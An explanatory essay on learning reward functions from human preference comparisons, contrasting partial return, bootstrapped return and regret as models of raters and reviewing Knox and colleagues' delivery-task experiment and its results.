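# Do human preference judgements track reward or value? What the answer means for learning from feedback

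## Reward, value and learning from comparisons

Reward learning from human preferences trains a machine for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a scoring rule to many such picks, and a learning system then practises until its behaviour scores well. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and, most consequentially, language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method usually assumes that people choose by adding up the good and bad things they saw happen, but there are reasons to doubt this.

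*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the doubt with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, but the clip stops just before the impact, so the car is still undamaged. In the second, the car starts on the point of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Anyone who counts only the damage inside the clips has to prefer the first, where the car is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of their readers will prefer the second, and they are probably right.

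It is less obvious why. A viewer might like the second clip because it ends in a safe place, because things improved so much between its start and end, or because the driving was good. All of these reasons favour the same clip here, so we cannot tell from the choice alone which of them influenced the viewer.

### Reward and value

The vocabulary for telling such reasons apart comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which for the car means its position, speed and direction. An *action* is what the driver does at that moment, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Each action leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, a single number that measures how good that step was in itself. The *return* is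 the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. In some tasks later rewards count for less, so a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. A factor of 1 means that timing makes no difference.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from it, given a policy and a belief about how the world responds to actions. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. A state can give little reward and still have a high value, because states that give more reward regularly follow it. They treat reward as primary, since values are only predictions of rewards, but they add that people and machines should choose actions by value because doing so brings the most reward over time. If people do act this way, it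 would be a little odd for them to judge other people's actions by reward alone.

(The word has a second sense, which causes trouble. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, warns that "value" also means a moral principle in discussions of AI alignment, and that papers on RLHF do not always keep the two apart. Whether raters respond to value is a question about forecasts of reward and has nothing to do with moral principles.)

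Two more quantities apply to actions. The *action value* is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, in other words how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from there. In symbols, and in line with OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, with $s$ for a state, $a$ for an action, $\pi$ for the policy, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor:

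$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\,\big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\big]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the randomness in the policy and the world. A star in place of $\pi$ marks the optimal policy, which achieves the highest value from every state. Since $V^{*}(s)$ equals the largest $Q^{*}(s,a)$ over the actions available in $s$, the optimal advantage $A^{*}$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

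A corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 illustrates this. The task ends at the goal, cell 5. From any other cell, a walker can step left or right. Every step earns a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A step left from cell 0 leaves the walker in place but still earns −1. The best policy is to always step right, which takes $5-k$ steps from cell $k$, so $V^{*}(k)=-(5-k)$. The table compares these values with those for a walker who steps left or right with equal probability.

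| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the next step | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |
| Value, always stepping right | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Value, tossing a coin | −30 | −28 | −24 | −18 | −10 | 0 |

Cells 1 and 4 have the same reward but different values. The size of the difference depends on who is walking, because cell 4 is one step from the end for a competent walker and ten steps from it, on average, for the coin-tosser. So a person who judges how promising a situation looks has to assume, knowingly or not, something about who will act in it.

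An action's advantage is its action value minus the state value. At cell 2, a step left costs 1 and leads to a cell worth −4, so its action value is −5. The state value is −3, so the optimal advantage is −2, one for the wasted step and one for the step that undoes it. A step right has an optimal advantage of 0. Under the coin-tosser's policy, a step right from cell 4 has an advantage of +9, because it finishes in one step a task that would otherwise take ten on average. Discounting would change the numbers but not their order. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the optimal value of cell 0 is about −4.1 instead of −5.

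### From choices to a trained policy

The reward is given in the corridor, but for most tasks that people care about, somebody has to infer it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the procedure that most later work follows. Others had already trained systems on human comparisons, mostly in small problems with hand-picked features, but Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games.

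The procedure starts with an untrained policy that acts more or less at random. A program cuts *segments* out of its behaviour, which are sequences of states and actions usually much shorter than the whole task, and shows them in pairs to a *rater*. In the 2017 experiments a segment was a film clip of one to two seconds, and the raters, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, needed three to five seconds per pair. The rater picks one of the clips, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. The program stores both segments with the answer, divides a tie equally between them, and discards the pairs that the rater could not compare.

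The next step needs a *preference model*, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Give each segment $\sigma$ a score $u(\sigma)$. Then

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{u(\sigma_1)}}{e^{u(\sigma_1)}+e^{u(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(\sigma_1)-u(\sigma_2))}}$$

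where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points is an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

A neural network supplies the scores, and training adjusts it until the formula fits the recorded answers. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair with a clear winner, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, and the total is a sum over all the pairs $i$ in the data:

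$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{i}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first segment, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and one half each for a tie. Suppose that the network scores the scrape at −2 and everything else in the two car clips at 0. The formula then gives an 88 per cent chance that a rater will prefer the car heading for the wall. A rater who does prefer it adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who prefers the scraped car adds 2.13. If enough raters prefer the scraped car, training will change the network's scores.

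Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the learned reward as it can. The improved policy produces new clips for the raters to compare, and the cycle continues, with all of its parts running at the same time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. With 700 human comparisons per task, their robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

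The Bradley–Terry formula has no opinion about what $u$ should be. A rater could score a clip by its ending or by the skill on display, and the formula and the loss would stay exactly as they are. The assumption enters with one further equation:

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

in which $\hat r$ is the learned reward and the sum runs over the steps of the segment and no further. This sum is the segment's *partial return*. Nothing before the first frame or after the last one contributes to it. Christiano and colleagues also left out discounting, which, as they remark, treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

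The same assumption appears elsewhere in their paper. They define preferences as "generated by" a reward function when the segment with the larger sum always wins, and the simulated rater they use for comparison follows that rule. Their written instructions push the human raters the same way. Contractors were told to choose the clip in which better things happen, to decide only on what they saw in it, and, for the Atari games, not to worry about how the player had got into its situation. This reads like an attempt to make the assumption true, presumably because people judge differently without such instructions.

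The 2017 results hint that the learned reward took in more than the events in the clips. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting policy beat one that the same kind of algorithm had trained on the game's own score. On the robot tasks, training with 1,400 simulated comparisons led to slightly better performance than training with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues guess that this was because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that is typically followed by high reward, which is almost the definition of behaviour with high value. They counted this as a benefit, and on those tasks it was one. The robot result is more surprising than the Enduro one because the simulated rater did judge by partial return, so a network can evidently learn some value even when the rater's judgements don't include it.

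*SP3O* (2026), which proposes an alternative to partial return, reports that most existing work still assumes it. The paper explains that the assumption is convenient because a reward model can compute the sum directly for each pair of segments. *UBP2* (2026), a recent method for learning more from a small number of comparisons, fits the same formula to the same sums. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that for language models almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. There the state is usually the prompt and the action is the entire response, so a segment is one step long and its partial return is the reward model's score for the response.

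### Three questions that are easy to run together

Only experiments can settle what raters respond to. In their data from 2022, Knox and colleagues found that the quality of the decisions in a segment predicted people's choices better than partial return did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites this finding as its reason for not using partial return to simulate human answers.

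A designer may also ask what raters *ought* to respond to. The answer need not match what they respond to now, because training, instructions or a different interface might change their habits. Knox and colleagues treat this as a question of which way of judging would give a learner the most information about the goal. A rater in the corridor who followed the 2017 instructions exactly would call a tie between any two clips of equal length that stop short of the goal, because their partial returns are the same. Even from a thousand such answers, all correct, a learner could not tell which direction the goal is in.

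A learner can infer the wrong reward when its formula assumes one score and the rater uses another. Suppose one clip shows the walker going from cell 2 to cell 4, and another shows it going from cell 2 to cell 0. Both have a partial return of −2, but raters choose the first 88 per cent of the time because it gets closer to the goal. A learner that assumes partial return can fit those answers only by giving the two steps to the right a total reward 2 points higher than the two steps to the left, although the true totals are equal. The learned reward is supposed to describe single steps, but it now includes the raters' forecast, which they based on knowing where the goal was.

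How much this matters seems to depend on the kind of forecast the rater made. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Knox and others, says that such a learned reward approximates the optimal advantage and that maximising it still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives more cause for concern. But it assumes a different rater, who adds the value of a clip's last state to the rewards within the clip, so the two papers can both be right.

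## What a comparison between two segments could measure

The two raters at the end of the last section differ only in $u(\sigma)$, the score they give a segment in the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers have proposed four main scores. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* treats partial return and regret as the mainstream choices. The other two lie between those two.

A segment has $T$ steps, starting in state $s_0$ and ending in state $s_T$. The action $a_t$ at step $t$ earns the reward $r_t$. We ignore discounting for now.

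### Four scores

Partial return is the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t$$

This sum can miss large differences between clips of a chess game. Suppose a player earns a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. In one clip the player blunders away the queen, and in another the player captures the opponent's queen for free. Both clips end mid-game, so both have a partial return of 0, and a rater who goes by partial return has no basis for preferring either. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this happens in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, and they gave chess, go and soccer as examples.

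A sensible rater would look at the board. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, also use chess, and they think it reasonable that a rater's judgement depends on how the game will probably go on from the last position. That position has a value, here the chance of winning from it, although no move in the clip has earned any reward. Their score adds this value to the partial return:

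$$\text{bootstrapped return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+V(s_T)$$

The score is "bootstrapped" because it uses an estimate for the part of the return that nobody has seen yet. If the blunder leaves the first player with a 10 per cent chance of winning and the capture gives the second a 90 per cent chance, the two clips score 0.1 and 0.9.

The next score also takes account of where the segment began. Knox and colleagues call it deterministic regret:

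$$\text{deterministic regret}=V^{*}(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+V^{*}(s_T)\Big)$$

The first term is the expected return from the first state under optimal play. The bracket is the segment's reward plus the expected return from the last state under optimal play. The difference is therefore how far the segment fell short of optimal play from the start. Lower is better, so the Bradley–Terry formula uses deterministic regret with its sign reversed as the score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call the reversed figure the change in expected return and treat it as a separate preference model.

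Regret proper has no separate terms for the start and the end. It adds up how far each action fell short of the best action available at the time:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^{*}(s_t,a_t)$$

No term of this sum can be negative, and the total is zero only if every action was optimal. The sign again has to change before it can serve as a score, which gives

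$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

### How the two kinds of regret are related

In a task without chance, the last two formulas always give the same number, even though one appears to measure the overall effect of a segment and the other the quality of its individual decisions.

To see why, take a single step. If the action can lead to only one next state, its action value is the reward plus the value of that state, $Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^{*}(s_{t+1})$. The shortfall of the action is then $V^{*}(s_t)-r_t-V^{*}(s_{t+1})$. Adding up the shortfalls of all the steps gives

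$$\big[V^{*}(s_0)-r_0-V^{*}(s_1)\big]+\big[V^{*}(s_1)-r_1-V^{*}(s_2)\big]+\dots+\big[V^{*}(s_{T-1})-r_{T-1}-V^{*}(s_T)\big]$$

The sum telescopes: the value of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. The remaining expression, $V^{*}(s_0)$ minus the rewards minus $V^{*}(s_T)$, is deterministic regret.

A rater can therefore reach the same score either by grading every decision or by comparing the first frame with the last and allowing for what happened in between. The second method is probably closer to what people do with a clip of a second or two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose it when they taught people to judge by regret, because they considered it conceptually simpler.

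Chance breaks the equality. When an action can have several results, the clip shows only one of them, and that one may be better or worse than the average. Call the difference the luck of the step:

$$\text{luck}_t=\big[r_t+V^{*}(s_{t+1})\big]-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)$$

Knox and colleagues add this term to the deterministic regret of each step, which cancels the observed result and leaves only the shortfall of the decision. So regret equals deterministic regret plus the total luck in the segment. Luck averages to zero over many repetitions of the same action, but a rater sees the action only once.

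### Three walks along the corridor

The corridor from the last section is deterministic, so a single column can show both kinds of regret. Every step earns −1, the goal is cell 5, and the optimal value of cell $k$ is $-(5-k)$. Here are three segments of two steps each.

| Segment | Start value | Partial return | End value | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cells 1, 2, 3 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
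| B: cells 3, 2, 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |
| C: cells 4, 3, 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Grading the steps one at a time gives the same regrets. Both steps of A are optimal. Each step of B goes left and has an optimal advantage of −2. C makes one such mistake and then a correct step. Putting the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives these probabilities:

| Choice | By partial return | By bootstrapped return | By regret |
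|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| C over B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

A and B visit the same three cells in opposite order, so their average distance to the goal is the same. *SP3O* uses this kind of pair to argue that a rater will favour movement towards the goal even when the average distance is equal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show a pair on a grid that, like A and B, has partial returns of −2 each and regrets of 0 and 4. They suspect that their readers will prefer the segment with lower regret. Most readers probably will, but they would pick the same segment if they judged by bootstrapped return.

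Separating bootstrapped return from regret takes a pair like A and C. C ends one step from the goal and A ends two steps from it, so the walker in C should arrive first. But that walker has spent both steps getting back to where it began, while the walker in A has made no mistakes. A rater who goes by bootstrapped return gives C credit for its good position, although the walker did nothing to earn it. A rater who goes by regret gives no credit for position, and so rates a walk through cells 0, 1 and 2 exactly as good as one through cells 3, 4 and 5. Neither walk contains a mistake, even though the second has reached the goal and the first still has three steps to go. By bootstrapped return, the two walks score −5 and −2, and the second is preferred 95 per cent of the time.

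I don't expect every real rater to be at one of these two extremes, and the 2022 paper has a formula that allows for raters in between.

 In a task without chance, it gives each ingredient a weight:

$$u(\sigma)=w_1V^{*}(s_0)+w_2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+w_3V^{*}(s_T)$$

The weights (0, 1, 0) give partial return, (0, 1, 1) give bootstrapped return with the optimal value, and (−1, 1, 1) give regret with its sign reversed. Knox and colleagues included the second case because they found it plausible that raters tend to ignore the start of a clip. Weights can also fall in between. With (−1/3, 1, 1), for example, A and C both score about −2.67 and B about −5.33, so a rater with these weights would be undecided between A and C. A person's choice between A and C therefore shows roughly how much the starting position matters to them.

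The probabilities in the table depend on the scale of the rewards, but the rankings do not. If every step gave a reward of −2 instead of −1, all the gaps would double, and a rater who goes by bootstrapped return would choose C over A 88 per cent of the time instead of 73. Under the formula, the larger the scale, the closer the rater comes to always picking the segment with the higher score.

Discounting does not change the rankings of A, B and C either. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{t}$ and the end value by $\gamma^{T}$, and the intermediate values still cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bootstrapped returns of A, B and C are about −3.4, −4.7 and −2.7, and their regrets are 0, 2.8 and 1.7. But Knox and colleagues cite research in psychology and economics finding that people typically do not shrink future rewards by a constant factor per step, and they suggest that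 other discounting formulas may suit human judgements better.

### Outcomes and decisions

Knox and colleagues use a lottery ticket to explain why they correct for luck. To put numbers on the example, suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability one in a thousand. Buying it earns −0.9 on average, so the best decision is not to buy, which earns 0. Suppose also that nothing happens afterwards, so the end value is zero and bootstrapped return equals partial return.

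| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a losing ticket | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Buys the winning ticket | 99 | −99 | 0.9 |

By either of the first two scores, the winner is almost certain to beat the person who bought nothing. The winner's deterministic regret is negative because the outcome was better than the expected outcome under the best policy. By regret proper, the winner and the loser are equal because they made the same decision, and the person who bought nothing beats either of them 71 per cent of the time.

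It makes sense to judge a choice either by its outcome or by its odds. We congratulate lottery winners, but we also advise our friends not to play. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. They also concede that if raters go by what they saw happen, deterministic regret is the better model of them, even in tasks that involve chance. Regret proper demands more of raters, who can see a jackpot but have to know the odds to see that the ticket was a bad buy.

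Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the same split with a delivery van on a grid. The van loses 1 for every move and gains 50 at its destination. If it enters a tunnel, it comes out of another tunnel chosen at random, and if there is a sheep at that exit, the van loses 50 and the trip ends. They compare two clips, one with the better outcome, which ranks higher by change in expected return, and one with the better driving, which ranks higher by regret. They point out that the human data from 2022 came from a task without chance, where the two scores are the same. Those data are evidence that raters consider more than partial return, but they cannot show whether raters make allowances for bad luck.

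### When the scores agree

The four scores rank two segments in the same way if the steps involve no chance and the segments share a start state and both finish in terminal states. Without chance, regret equals deterministic regret. When the start state is shared, $V^{*}(s_0)$ appears in both segments' scores and cancels, which leaves the difference in bootstrapped return, provided that the rater uses the optimal value. No more reward can follow a terminal state, so the end values are zero and only partial return is left. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return give identical probabilities in this special case.

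For example, suppose one walker goes from cell 3 straight to the goal, and another starts from cell 3, steps back to cell 2, and then walks to the goal. Their partial returns are −2 and −4, and so are their bootstrapped returns. Their regrets are 0 and 2. The two walks differ by 2 on every score, so each score gives the direct walk a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

If any one of the conditions is dropped, the scores can disagree again. The lottery clips have the same start and both reach the end, but they involve chance. A and C involve no chance, but they start in different cells. Walks from cell 2 to cell 4 and to cell 0 have the same start, but neither finishes the task, so they tie on partial return and differ by 4 points on the other scores.

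Complete episodes from a common starting point often come close to meeting the conditions, but raters in this method usually see short clips cut from the middle of a long task, which rarely do. An experimenter who always shows pairs with the same start state, in a deterministic task, cannot find out whether raters use regret or bootstrapped return with the optimal value. For language models, where a segment is usually a single response, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the differences between the preference models effectively disappear.

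### Whose value?

Three of the four scores require the value of at least one state, and regret proper requires values at every step. As the coin-tosser example showed, a state's value depends on who will act from that state onward. The scores differ in who that is assumed to be, or in who the rater is free to imagine.

Both kinds of regret assume optimal play. This gives a standard that doesn't change while the machine is learning, but the rater has to know what optimal play looks like. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal segments, and that this will be less true of raters with less expertise. Taken literally, the assumption fails in chess. With perfect play on both sides, every position is either won or not, so its value is 1 or 0, and for most positions nobody knows which. A rater who says that White has a 70 per cent chance of winning must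 be thinking of players who make mistakes.

*SP3O* proposes that raters judge value under the policy they are watching. It scores a segment by adding the discounted rewards before the last step to an estimate of that step's action value under this policy, and it allows the estimate to be wrong by a limited amount. The paper argues that a rater may not know how an ideal robot would move, but can watch this robot and guess how it will continue. That seems reasonable, though the paper offers no evidence that people judge this way. In its robot experiments, a program replaces the rater and scores each segment using the rewards the robot actually collected afterwards.

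A segment's bootstrapped return also changes as the policy improves. While the walker in the corridor is still tossing a coin at every step, A has a bootstrapped return of −20. Once the walker has learned to go right, the same segment scores −4. Old and new answers would then be based on different scores, so a learner could not simply pool them. *SP3O* avoids this problem by collecting new comparisons for each version of the policy it samples from, but it needs a great many of them.

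Marklund and Van Roy make the weakest assumption. Their $V$ stands for whatever future the rater imagines, and the rater may be wrong about how the agent will act or how the world will respond. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly on a small grid. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, for a reward of −1. The other shows two steps by a different route, for a total reward of −2. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end can reasonably prefer the second clip despite its lower reward. A rater who thinks a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, prefers the first.

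The same can happen in the corridor. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that stepping left from cell 0 also leads to the goal. This rater would think cell 1 is only two steps from the goal, like cell 3. The table compares this rater with one who assumes optimal play in the real corridor and one who expects the walker to keep tossing a coin. The last column gives the partial return plus the change in value from the start to the end of the segment. For the two raters who assume optimal play, this sum is the negative of regret.

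| Future that the rater assumes | Bootstrapped return of A, B, C | Partial return plus change in value of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | −4, −6, −3 | 0, −4, −2 |
| Coin-tossing | −20, −30, −12 | +8, −12, −2 |
| Optimal play, with a second way to the goal on the left | −4, −4, −3 | −2, −2, −2 |

Replacing the expert walker with a coin-tosser changes the numbers a great deal, but the three segments keep the same order in both columns because cells nearer the goal are better for either walker. This would not hold everywhere. For example, a narrow ridge just below a summit is a good position for an expert climber but a terrible one for a beginner.

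The mistaken belief disrupts the order more. By bootstrapped return, the rater no longer prefers walking towards the goal to walking away from it, and by regret all three segments are equally good. Like the other two raters, this one wants the walker to reach the goal as quickly as possible, and is wrong only about the layout of the corridor.

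## Experiments on how people compare segments

A rater's choice between two segments depends on what they want and what they expect to happen next. To find out whether raters judge by reward or by value, an experimenter has to know what the raters want. In most applications of reward learning nobody knows this, because the method is meant to find it out.

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that their robots did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. They suggested that this was because the learning procedure "assigns positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". A simulated rater gave the answers behind this result, so it is not evidence about whether people judge by reward or value.

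People did rate clips of Enduro, where the simulated rater was little help because a car that drives at random rarely overtakes another. They preferred clips that showed progress towards overtaking, which looks like judgement by value. But they may have thought that catching up with another car was good in itself, in which case they were adding up rewards other than those in the game's score. The evidence for the Enduro policy's success also comes from a single training run. In most of the games, human answers were about as useful as the simulated rater's or slightly less useful, although raters' mistakes and disagreements between contractors may have hidden some benefit.

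Telling these readings apart takes a task whose reward the raters have learned beforehand. Knox and colleagues built one for their 2022 study.

### The delivery task

The delivery van from the previous section drives around a grid of 10 by 10 cells, this time without tunnels, so nothing depends on chance. As before, the reward is −1 for a move on ordinary white road, +50 for reaching the destination, and −50 for hitting a sheep, which ends the trip. A move on brick has a reward of −2. Some cells also hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The van can't drive through houses or off the map, but it still receives the penalty for a move if it tries. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but a coin can at best cancel the penalty for a move, so the van never gains by circling around one. From every cell, the best plan is to drive to the destination.

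Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route hard to work out from most cells, as in many real tasks. This makes the test a little harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognize optimal driving.

The raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 5 dollars each. They read about the task and drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. The instructions gave every reward in US dollars and described the goal as getting the best financial result for the van. After two practice trips on the test map, each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long. Raters could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

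They also discarded 93 of the 143 raters. Of these, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and the other 35 had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

Knox and colleagues started with nearly 30 million possible pairs and deliberately picked many on which partial return and regret favour different segments. For example, suppose the van is on plain white road, well away from the destination, with a coin one cell behind it. In the first segment it drives three cells towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. In the second it backs onto the coin, drives forward and backs onto the coin again, for a partial return of −1. A rater who goes by partial return prefers the second segment. But the van in the first segment ends four cells closer to the destination, so its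 last state is worth 4 more. The first segment's regret is therefore 0 and the second's is 2, so a rater who goes by regret prefers the first.

### What the raters chose

If people respond to value as well as reward, value should affect their choices even when the difference in partial return stays the same. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 and, separately, on pairs that differed by exactly 2, the only differences with enough suitable pairs. For each segment, they calculated the change in state value, which is the value of the last state minus that of the first. The larger this change was relative to the other segment's, the more often people preferred the segment. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs, with p below 0.0001.

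Raters who only added up rewards would have shown no such correlation, so this is good evidence that partial return leaves something out, though not that it is irrelevant. To compare whole preference models, Knox and colleagues tested how well each one predicted answers it had not been fitted to. They divided the answers into ten parts, fitted the scale of the rewards on nine, measured the cross-entropy loss on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test. Fitting the scale matters because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model would otherwise score worse if its scale implied that raters are more consistent than they are.

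The table gives the average losses. The last column converts each loss $L$ into a probability, $e^{-L}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answers people chose.

| Score in the formula | Average loss | Average probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, every pair 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Weighted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 | 58% |

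Regret predicts people's preferences better than partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models and people who see the same pair do not always agree. Still, the improvement from 54 to 56 per cent is modest, especially for pairs chosen to bring out the difference between the models. The gap might well be smaller on clips cut at random from a robot's behaviour.

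The difference is unlikely to be a fluke, though. A log-likelihood difference of 0.047 per answer adds up to about 85 over 1,812 answers, so the full data set is about $10^{37}$ times more probable under regret than under partial return. That figure treats the answers as independent, which they are not, because they came from 50 people with settled habits. But only a very large correction would reduce it to something chance could explain.

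Knox and colleagues also tried giving each model a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done at 10 per cent. To their surprise, none of the losses improved.

### Regret or bootstrapped return?

The weighted mix in the last row is the formula with three adjustable weights from the previous section. It fits best, as expected, because partial return and regret are both special cases of it, so its weights are more informative than its loss. When the weights are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the value of the first state has a weight of −0.53 and the value of the last state has a weight of 0.94.

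The raters therefore gave the end of a segment almost exactly the weight that both regret and bootstrapped return require. They gave the start a weight about halfway between bootstrapped return's 0 and regret's −1. In the corridor example, walk A goes from cell 1 to cell 3 without a mistake, while walk C steps back from cell 4 and returns to it. With the fitted weights, a rater would choose C over A about 45 per cent of the time. On the same scale, the figure would be about 58 per cent for bootstrapped return and about 34 per cent for regret.

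A weight of one half could describe a typical rater who only partly accounts for the starting position. It could also come from a mixed group in which some raters fully account for it and others ignore it, because Knox and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all raters. Difficulty in estimating values is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have reduced the weight on the last state, and that weight hardly fell.

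So the data do not show whether regret or bootstrapped return fits the human answers better. Knox and colleagues do not report a loss for bootstrapped return on those answers. The fitted weight is about equally far from both models, so bootstrapped return might do roughly as well as regret. The dataset is public, so anyone could check.

They did include bootstrapped return, under the name "expected return", when they used the human answers to learn reward functions. Regret matched or beat it at every training set size. This supports using regret to learn reward functions, but it is weaker evidence about how people compare segments, for reasons that also apply to partial return.

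### Learning a reward from the answers

Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 answers at random into sets of equal size and learned a reward function from each set, once assuming partial return and once assuming regret. Each reward function had only six numbers to learn, one for each map feature that could affect the reward. They then computed the best policy for each learned reward and scored it under the true reward, with 0 for driving at random and 1 for the best possible driving. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal.

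| Answers in each set | Number of sets | Near-optimal driving | p-value for the difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |
| 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
| 91 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| 181 | 10 | Always, with both | 0.028 |
| 362 | 5 | Always, with both | 0.043 |
| 906 | 2 | Always, with both | not tested |
| 1,812 | 1 | Always, with both | not tested |

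(The p-value for five sets relies on an approximation. With only five pairs of scores, the exact two-sided version of this test cannot give less than 0.0625.)

With a couple of hundred answers, the choice of assumption hardly mattered. Regret still scored higher in nearly every large set, but both policies drove well. Regret's advantage was that it needed fewer answers. The results were similar when Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The two assumptions did about equally well with 18, 181, 906 or 1,812 answers. Regret did better at the remaining sizes, and with 91 or 362 answers partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as regret did.

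Partial return did this well only with help from the second of two stages of data collection. With just the 1,437 answers from the first stage, regret scored 0.999, while partial return scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random. In the first-stage pairs, both segments always had the same number of moves before any trip ended. Raising the reward for every move by the same amount would therefore have raised both partial returns equally, so a learner using partial return could not tell from the answers whether an extra move was good or bad. A learner that gets this wrong may keep the van driving for ever.

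Knox and colleagues collected the second stage solely to fix this. It included pairs in which one trip ends a move or two earlier than the other. When they took only those pairs out again, the score went back to −12.7. (Their appendix puts the second stage at 311 answers, but the total of 1,812 implies 375.)

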